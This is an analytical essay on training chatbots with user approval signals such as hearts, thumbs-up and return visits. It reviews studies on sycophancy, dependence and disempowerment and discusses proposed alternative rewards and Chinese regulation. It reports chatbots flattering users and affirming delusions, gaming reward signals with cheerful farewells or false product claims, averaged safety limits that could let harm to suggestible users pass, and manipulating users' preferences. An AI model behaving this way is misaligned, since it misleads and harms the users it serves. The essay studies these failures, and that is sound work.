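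A 28% rise means 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The 95% interval for that rise is roughly 19% to 37%, and for the moderate version it is 1% to 19%. Both intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but the same user may send dozens of prompts, so the true intervals are probably wider and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula converts score gaps into preference rates, which are easier to interpret. If each version's gap from the baseline were the same on every prompt (0.25 points for the aggressive version), annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time and to the moderate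 version's about 52% of the time. The loss was therefore modest, but the claim in the paper's introduction that the method maintained helpfulness and safety isn't quite true.

The decline occurred because adding a third reward reduces the share of the other two. The weight on helpfulness fell from 70% of the total to 64% and then 54%. The cause is clear because Meta's versions differed only in the weight on hearts. OpenAI suspected the same kind of dilution in April 2025, but Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, so their result makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible without confirming it.

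The team read the replies and found that the chatbot had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye. Users tend to send a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot repeatedly answered with a farewell. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

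Chai's continuation label would have had the opposite effect, because it counts the last replies of every conversation as bad. The Google Assistant's dialogue manager, chosen for engagement, ended more of its turns with questions. Whether a chatbot prolongs conversations or ends them quickly can thus depend on which user actions the developer rewards. None of these rewards measures whether users got what they came for.

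On a fixed set of prompts, the average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. Both figures lie within the intervals for live users, so on average the chatbot was earning real hearts rather than exploiting errors in the reward model. A more accurate reward model, or an ensemble of them, might stop the chatbot from answering gibberish with a goodbye, but the chatbot would still learn to be bubbly, because users do reward that. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would change the goal itself, but they left this for later work.

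### What OpenAI and Meta say they aim for

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. She said it also pays attention to whether they return, because that shows the chatbot is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are reasonable evidence of usefulness when people consult a chatbot about spreadsheets, but much weaker evidence when they come back because they are lonely. Wong didn't give a measure to distinguish the two.

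User signals also help decide which model answers. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with a router that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. The router trains continuously on when users switch models, which answers they prefer, and measured correctness. It is a learned gate of the kind described earlier, and user approval is part of its reward. Correctness should counterbalance approval where answers can be checked, but much of what people discuss with a companion can't be checked this way.

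Meta's researchers are more explicit about the limits of their measure. They say hearts are a practical proxy and don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. They also plan to extend the method to retention, engagement and trust, though they acknowledge that retention is harder to model because it depends on much besides any particular reply. Training on retention would bring the chatbot's reward closer to the company's commercial interest, but not obviously closer to the user's interest.

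Outsiders can test how a released model behaves, and their results can support or undermine a company's claim to have made its chatbot safer. In October 2025 the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found the newer model better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

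Claims about the reward are harder to check. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it has reduced the influence of user feedback, because it publishes neither the weights nor the results of its A/B tests. Meta published its weights, but its live results depend on private logs, and the researchers removed the numbers from their graph of predicted and actual hearts. Outside researchers could repeat the training method with other users' reactions, but that wouldn't show what Meta AI or ChatGPT is being trained to maximise now.

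## Studies of whether highly rated replies serve users

OpenAI and Meta recorded which replies users liked, but not what happened to those users afterwards. Several research groups have measured both, usually by having people rate a chatbot and then asking them, for example, whether they intend to apologise to a friend or how lonely they have been.

### Agreement against accuracy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an early test, compared replies that agree with a user's mistaken belief to replies that correct it. In a non-negligible share of cases, both people and preference models (reward models trained on comparisons) chose a well-written reply that agreed with the user over a correct one.

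The researchers also used best-of-N selection with the preference model for Anthropic's Claude 2. As N grew, the selected replies gave more sycophantic feedback on users' work and repeated users' mistakes more often. A preference model adjusted to disfavour sycophancy consistently selected less sycophantic replies. The chatbot could therefore write better answers, but the ordinary preference model ranked them too low.

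This showed that the error exists but not how common it is in ordinary preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for it in three public collections of human comparisons, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the difference varied between collections and was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data would probably learn a slight general bias towards agreement and a stronger one on certain topics.

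### Advice about quarrels

A chatbot can flatter people without agreeing with them. If a user writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" both contradicts and flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of sycophancy, which fact-checking would miss. They circulated the work in 2025, and *Science* published it the following March.

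Researchers first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. In 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. For descriptions of harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the approval rate was 47%. For general requests for advice, it was 48 percentage points above the 39% rate in human answers. The figures for harmful acts and general advice count only replies that took a clear position, and a typical model did so for fewer than a third of the requests.

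Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested what such approval does. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which Reddit readers had blamed the person they were playing. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the difference between the approving and disapproving versions, on scales from 1 to 7:

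| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

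All these differences are statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

The live chat is closest to ordinary use, and its effects are the smallest. Its confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.4 points for rated quality and 1.9 for willingness to make amends, so the approving chatbot raised rated quality by about a third of a standard deviation and lowered willingness to make amends by about a quarter. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one with the approving chatbot gives the higher quality rating about 59% of the time and is less willing to make amends about 57% of the time. The preference for the approving chatbot is modest, but a training procedure that rewards quality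 ratings would favor approval in every conversation about a quarrel.

Participants rated a reply lower when the researchers said it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. A warm, human-like tone didn't significantly change the effect on their judgements either. Many described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair", although it largely repeated their own view and mentioned the other person's perspective less often.

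Whether the approving chatbot harmed people depends on who was in the right. Reddit's readers had judged that for the imagined quarrels, but nobody had for the live chats, where some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also lacked a neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show how the effects of an approving adviser differ from those of a disapproving one, but not how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't follow people to see whether they made up.

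### Time spent and loneliness

Loneliness and dependence take longer to develop. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to either personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

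The assignment affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. A developer who rewarded time spent would therefore choose the engaging voice, which raised it by 42% over text.

The effects on well-being were much smaller. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people in the two voice groups were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than the text group on a scale from 1 to 4, a difference of about a twentieth of the standard deviation. They were also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Personal topics made people 0.03 points lonelier than topics of their own choice did, but reduced their dependence by 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

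However, these aren't the full effects of the random assignment. The voices themselves made people talk for longer, and longer use went with worse outcomes, so adjusting for time removes part of what the voices did. For emotional dependence, the adjusted difference between the engaging voice and text is −0.11 points, and the coefficient for daily time is 0.10. If that coefficient is per minute, the difference without the adjustment is about

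$$-0.11 + 0.10 \times (6.16 - 4.35) = +0.07,$$

and the engaging voice comes out slightly worse than text. The favourable result for voice thus answers a hypothetical question about people who talk for equally long, which the people in the trial didn't do.

The trial's best-known finding is that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more for that reason. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample. Without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers can't rule out the season or the holidays as the cause of either change.

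### Liking a chatbot and missing it

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that differed in friendliness. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The strength ran from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (effusive, with claims of feelings and a life of its own). In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned them to discuss either emotional matters or political questions.

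The table shows the average effect of each assignment. The first four rows are in points on scales from 0 to 100, and the last is in standard deviations, with 95% intervals:

| | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
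| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |

Relationship-seeking chatbots were more popular than colder ones but left people no healthier. The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small benefit, and the result for social health, which covers loneliness and social contact, was similar (+0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). Because this comparison doesn't include people who used no chatbot, it doesn't show whether either kind was good for people.

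Popularity also depended on when the researchers asked. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to about 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the formal ones more so. A reward based on first impressions would therefore overstate the advantage of friendliness by a factor of more than two and a half, even if the developer cared only about how engaging people found the chatbot.

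Participants grew sadder each week about their conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they consider a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. These figures need some caution because the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret at the end of a daily routine.

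Engagement and attachment were both highest at a strength of 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3 on the same scale. A developer who started there and followed users' ratings would make the chatbot somewhat friendlier, stopping at about the strength where people become most attached to it.

The table also suggests that the choice of question matters, because ratings of helpfulness matched the outcomes better than ratings of likeability did. Users rated the relationship-seeking versions more likeable but not more helpful, and these versions brought no gain in health. Users also rated emotional conversations more likeable but less helpful than political ones, and the emotional conversations left them slightly worse off than the political ones did. Two comparisons are weak evidence, though, and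 the quality ratings in Cheng's experiments favoured the flattering replies, so asking about helpfulness or quality instead of likeability doesn't always solve the problem.

### Approval and regret in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use of Claude, whereas participants in trials know that they are in a study. The researchers, several of whom worked at Anthropic, including the first author, looked for conversations that could disempower the user. They define this as leaving users with false beliefs or with value judgements that aren't really their own, or leading them to act against their values. A language model read the transcripts so that the researchers didn't need to.

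In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which the model detected in 0.076% of conversations. Typically, a user said they were being watched or had a divine mission, and Claude emphatically agreed. Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8% of those carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

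The researchers examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of risk, exchanges with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average exchange. This was consistent across subjects, so it wasn't only because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

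The ratings changed once there were signs that the harm had happened, but only for some kinds of harm:

- **False beliefs:** when users had visibly adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-up was still above average. Most went on believing it, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.
- **Actions and value judgements:** when users had acted against their values or taken over a judgement that wasn't theirs, the share was well below average. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then complained that it hadn't sounded like them.

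The second result is partly a product of the method. The main evidence that someone had acted against their values was that they said they regretted it, and people who have just expressed regret naturally rate the conversation badly. The first result is more worrying for anyone who trains on ratings, because users who don't know they were misled have no reason to withhold a thumbs-up.

Little is known about regret that comes later. The researchers found signs of regrettable action in 0.018% of the December conversations, or about 270, and of false beliefs taking hold in 0.048%, or about 720. They regard both as lower bounds, because they could examine only one conversation at a time. Someone who sends a message and loses a friend over it a week later is unlikely to reopen the chat to report it. No one has asked people who gave a thumbs-up whether they would still give it later.

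The comparison has two other weaknesses. The researchers don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and Claude may also have been unusually attentive in the conversations that carried these risks. The model that judged the risks, Claude Opus 4.5, was within one level of human judges in over 95% of cases. That is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), because a judge that called everything "mild" would fail only on the severe cases.

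The team also tested whether Anthropic's training reward would favour such replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 replies to each, and had a preference model trained for helpful, honest and harmless answers choose the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. Unlike users' raw ratings, the preference model therefore didn't favour disempowering replies, but it didn't select against them either. Choosing among 32 replies also can't show what kind of replies prolonged training would produce.

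### Evidence that chatbots help

Kirk and Fang cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, in some cases after brief use, and work suggesting that they may help prevent suicide. Kirk's results offer one way to reconcile those findings with the lack of a lasting gain. Immediately after a conversation, people who had used relationship-seeking versions felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than people who had used relationship-avoiding ones. That advantage shrank over the weeks and didn't carry over into their emotional health at the end. Measuring loneliness right after a chat may therefore detect real relief that a later questionnaire would miss.

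Brief relief from distress has some value, but whether it is worth having depends on what the chatbot replaces. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 21-day trial in which some participants talked daily to Replika, a companion chatbot, and the others played word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the two groups didn't differ overall in loneliness, social health or their relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. With only 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, in either direction. But it is evidence that companion chatbots are not addictive for everyone who tries them.

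Over longer periods, the evidence is less favourable but also weaker. *Living with AI Companions* links sustained companionship to lower well-being, based on two surveys of Character.ai users about a year apart. The researchers attribute the link to less contact with people. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts and got consistent results when they excluded the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. Even so, as with heavy use in Fang's trial, people may turn to chatbots because they are lonely, rather than become lonely by using them.

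Experts also rate chatbots' advice highly. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies with 210 participants in all. Experts compared chatbots' answers to requests for advice with the top-voted answers on Reddit, and ranked the chatbots higher overall and on effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek advice from the same source again. Because the raters were experts with no personal stake, flattery is a less likely explanation for their approval. The result also complicates Cheng's use of Reddit as a standard, although a forum can be right about who is to blame in a quarrel and still give worse advice about what to do next.

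Advice that an expert considers good doesn't necessarily improve the life of the person who gets it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 British participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that the figure was still 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations, and that the researchers asked about well-being immediately after the conversation and again two weeks later. The advice did not improve well-being. People's readiness to follow it was therefore not a measure of how much it helped them, although a general questionnaire may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of one sensible change of diet or a better-worded job application.

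### Is it paternalistic to discount ratings?

Developers might conclude from these results that they should give less weight to what users say they like. The objection is that adults are entitled to judge what is good for them. Someone who dreads breaking up with a partner may be glad to have a chatbot write the message, and may give it a thumbs-up. If the company discounts that rating because its software classed the conversation as disempowering, it is putting its own view of a good life above the user's. The people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o made much the same complaint.

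Sharma and colleagues partly share this concern. They think people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant that substitutes its judgement for theirs, however well-intentioned, risks disempowering them. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and they acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A chatbot trained to send every moral question back to the user would also override someone who sincerely wanted an opinion.

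The best counterargument is that a thumbs-up isn't the user's considered judgement of their own interests. Users give it before they know how things turn out, and the studies show their views changing. Participants in Kirk's study liked the friendly chatbot less after a month, and some of Claude's users regretted messages they had been happy to send. Giving more weight to the later judgement doesn't override the user. Rewarding a chatbot for repeating people's side of a quarrel also doesn't respect their wishes when they believe they are getting an impartial opinion.

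When a reward is built from clicks, one person's taste for reassurance also changes the replies everyone gets. If the model can tell users apart, as in the experiments of Williams and colleagues, that taste changes the replies similar users get without asking. Leaving a click out of the reward takes nothing away from the person who gave it, because they can still ask for a warmer tone or a ready-made message.

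This argument works for people who are misinformed or would later change their minds. It is much weaker for someone who understands what a companion chatbot is, has used it for a year and still prefers its company in the evenings. The trials did not find that friendlier chatbots cause enough harm on average to justify overruling that person, and an observational study with so many dropouts doesn't show such harm either. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for acute crises, when they think the user's immediate safety should come before the user's autonomy.

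## Proposed rewards closer to user benefit

A rating given after a chatbot's advice has taken effect would be a better reward than an immediate click, but such ratings would be slow to collect, and users would have to follow bad advice before they could rate it. Researchers have therefore proposed rewards based on predictions of the advice's effects.

### Ratings given in hindsight

A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice on the spot is partly rating a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's own words shape that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome first:

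1. A simulated customer with a particular requirement asks the chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot has the list of their features.
2. The customer buys one product or none.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" works out whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares two such consultations in the light of their outcomes, and the chatbot trains on that preference.

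In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. With invented ratings from 1 to 5, the two methods rank the possible replies in opposite orders:

| Reply | Rating on the spot | Outcome | Rating in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Option C has 8K resolution" | 5 | The customer buys a television without 8K | 1 |
| "None of the three has 8K resolution" | 3 | The customer buys nothing | 4 |

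The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. If its output wrongly included 8K resolution one time in five, the false claim's average hindsight rating would be $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.8$, still well below 4. But the chatbot must not be able to cause these errors, so the developer has to keep the chatbot's claims out of the world model's prompt. If the prompt included the sentence "Option C has 8K resolution", the world model might repeat it as fact.

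Liang and colleagues scored each simulated customer's decision by its value to the customer. Buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best deal scores 1. After training on immediate ratings, a seven-billion-parameter model received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of customers' decisions was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the customers must have made one. Training on hindsight ratings raised the average value to 0.18, with an average rating of 0.41. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, the average value was still 0.12.

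The researchers then gave 200 people a shopping requirement and assigned them at random to one of two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test using only immediate ratings would have found no real difference between these chatbots. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented answers, training on immediate ratings lowered accuracy on questions from 57% to 50%, while accuracy after training on hindsight ratings was 58%.

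However, the human trial used only ten scenarios and answers generated in advance, and nobody spent their own money. The task was also easy to simulate, because the feature list determines whether a television suits the customer. No such list exists for advice about leaving a partner, and the effects of that advice may take years to appear.

The paper's theory shows why this delay matters. If the rater learns what happens in the first $N$ steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

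$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\underline r$ and $\bar r$ are the lowest and highest rewards the user can get in one step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 3.1 times the range of a single step's reward when $N = 10$, and 0.05 times when $N = 50$. Hindsight that ends before most of the consequences arrive therefore guarantees very little.

### Scoring the rest of the conversation

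Some of a reply's consequences appear within the same conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating what happens next. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ a possible continuation, the reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^{*}(h, m, f \mid g)\right].$$

This is an action value, estimated by playing the conversation forward instead of by training a network to predict it. The conversation's own score is approximately

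$$R^{*} = S - \min(\lambda n,\ 1) + J,$$

where $S$ measures how well the final product matches a reference solution, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem, and $n$ is the number of tokens (words or word pieces) that the user reads and writes. $J$ is a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for qualities such as engagement.

GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It receives the goal and instructions to behave like someone whose first request is vague. The simulation covers only the next few turns to save computation, and two turns gave a good balance between computation and results.

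In one example, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. A judge that scores single replies gives a higher score to a complete program, even though the program also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The reward that includes future turns is higher for a reply that first asks what the user needs.

Wu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way and compared it with the same model under instructions to ask clarifying questions:

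| | Instructions only | Trained on future turns |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics answers that were correct | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when editing documents (0 to 100) | 62 | 92 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5% on the tasks, but this is relative to low starting scores. If the mathematics test used all 200 problems in the dataset, the gain of four percentage points on it amounts to eight problems, which could easily be chance. Interactivity improved much more, but the training reward included a judge's score for it.

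The model also learned to ask questions too readily. On a separate test, it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original model, though it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

In a trial with 201 people who wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Together, these results are better evidence of benefit than either alone. The participants rated their own documents, so the trial doesn't show whether an employer or admissions officer would have preferred the documents written with the trained model. Some also complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

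Nothing in the method ties it to the user's goal except the developer's choice of $R^{*}$. Suppose a user wants help with a cover letter. One reply asks which job it is for, and another writes a single paragraph and promises a special trick in the next. With invented figures and a penalty of 0.2 per thousand tokens, the rewards are:

| | Asks about the job | Promises a trick |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the final letter, $S$ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
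| Tokens | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Judge's score for engagement, $J$ | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Reward with the length penalty | **1.2** | 0.7 |
| Reward without it | 1.4 | **1.5** |
| Reward if length counts in favour | 1.6 | **2.3** |

Without the penalty, the tease wins. A company could go further and set $R^{*}$ to the number of messages the user sends, without changing the simulated users or the training procedure. Chai's continuation label was already a crude version of this reward.

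Companionship chats are more vulnerable to this substitution than coding chats, because a chat about loneliness has no reference solution. Without $S$, the published formula would contain only the length penalty and a judge's rating of how engaging the chat was.

### Limits on what approval can buy

Adding several rewards together lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, as when Meta's chatbot received more hearts but became somewhat less helpful. A developer could instead maximise approval only among replies that meet minimum standards for accuracy and well-being.

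Suppose a user asks whether to invest their savings in a friend's restaurant. The scores below are invented. In the weighted sum, approval counts for half, and accuracy and well-being count for a quarter each. The lower limits are 0.8 for accuracy and 0.7 for well-being.

| Reply | Approval | Accuracy | Well-being | Weighted sum | Within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.75** | No |
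| Kind and accurate | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 | **Yes, chosen** |
| Blunt and thorough | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.64 | Yes |

The flattering reply has the highest weighted sum, but the limits exclude it. Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would also have worked here, because the kind reply would score 0.74 and the flattering one 0.71. But a reward model's approval score usually has no upper bound, so under any fixed weights a wrong reply could still win if its approval score were high enough.

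Hard limits also have drawbacks. Accuracy above the minimum earns no extra reward, so training would lower accuracy towards the minimum wherever less accurate replies win more approval. The limits would also reject an otherwise excellent reply with an accuracy score of 0.79.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a well-known way to train with a limit on harm. One model learns a reward $r$ from people's comparisons of how helpful replies are, and another learns a cost $c$ from comparisons of how harmful they are. Training aims to maximise the average reward, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost $\mathbb{E}[c]$ at or below a limit $\tau$. To do this, it maximises $r - \lambda c$, raising $\lambda$ while the average cost is above $\tau$ and lowering it while the average is below. Each step therefore uses a weighted sum, a form that *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference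 Optimization* (2024) also uses to train without reinforcement learning.

The limit applies to the average cost, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) presents as a relaxation of limiting the cost of outputs themselves. An average can conceal the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If a harmful reply costs 1, a sound one costs 0.01 and the limit is 0.05, a chatbot that harms the most suggestible 2% of users has an average cost of

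$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 0.03.$$

It passes, and $\lambda$ then falls, which weakens the penalty further. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty that applies whenever the average cost exceeds the limit, but this chatbot would escape that penalty too. One of the later methods listed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which could in principle expose rare, severe harm.

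Developers could also set separate limits for vulnerable groups or check every reply before sending it. Even if several models did the checking, training on the approved replies could still favour harmful ones that the checks miss, as happened with the filtering judge that Williams and colleagues tried. Well-being is especially hard to check, because people who compare two replies for harmfulness see only the text, and users can't fill in a well-being questionnaire about a reply they haven't received.

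### When a chatbot changes what people want

A person's wishes can also change between the conversation and the later rating, possibly because of the chatbot. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant maximises her later satisfaction, its best strategy may be to soothe her worries about health until she enjoys eating badly and rates the assistant well in hindsight. Hindsight ratings therefore don't protect Alice's original wish, although they do correct false expectations about a television.

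Carroll and colleagues describe the user by a reward function $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for everything that affects the user's judgement, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to be shown conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. It makes him a believer, and he then scores each further one at +100. If doing nothing counts as zero and Bob's current opinion decides every score, showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps earns

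$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

Converting Bob increases the system's reward once it plans three or more steps ahead. A reward that covers more of a conversation, such as CollabLLM's, can therefore give a system an incentive to manipulate people that a one-turn reward would not. Planning only one step ahead isn't safe either, because it favors clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later.

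The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count:

| Preferences that count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Converting Bob pays if the system plans far enough ahead |
| The user's at the end | Converting Bob pays even in one step, because his earlier objection no longer counts |
| The user's at the start | Old wishes stay in force after the user has outgrown them |
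| Those the user would have developed without the system | The system can't help the user develop better ones |
| The user's at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The user's at the next moment only | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set that is |
| Those of every version of the user, who must all find the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

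Respecting the user's original wishes can harm the user, even though it seems the safest answer. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he turns out to hate, and it keeps encouraging him because it doesn't take his later wishes into account.

Mathematics alone also can't determine which influence is acceptable. If the example involved piano lessons that Bob resents at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be the same, yet many people would approve of the influence. The paper makes this point about its own examples, and notes that some educational and therapeutic chatbots are meant to change people's minds.

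These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences. But a developer who chooses when to ask a user for a rating also chooses which of the user's changing preferences to serve.

### What the law restricts

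Legislators can avoid part of this problem by prohibiting certain results, such as dependence, even if the user comes to want them. China's Interim Measures on human-like interaction services go furthest of the laws considered here. They took effect on July 15, 2026, and cover chatbots that imitate a person and provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, question-answering tools, work assistants or education.

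According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, providers must not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They must also not design services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Other rules cover specific product behaviour:

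- A user who shows signs of excessive dependence must get reminders that the content comes from an AI, and reminders of time spent after every two consecutive hours.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not keep them by continuing the interaction.
- Minors may not use virtual partners or virtual family members at all.

The exit rule could apply to the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, if saying goodbye counts as asking to leave.

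The ban on designing for addiction is the provision most likely to apply to training rewards. A company that rewarded a companion chatbot for longer conversations, knowing that this made users dependent, would struggle to argue that it had not designed the service to be addictive. But the summary includes no ban on using engagement or retention as a reward, and a company could claim that it was measuring satisfaction.

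The measures regulate training data more directly by requiring providers to have separate consent, or another legal basis, to train on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. This could keep some of the most intimate chats, and the reactions to them, out of a reward model's training data.

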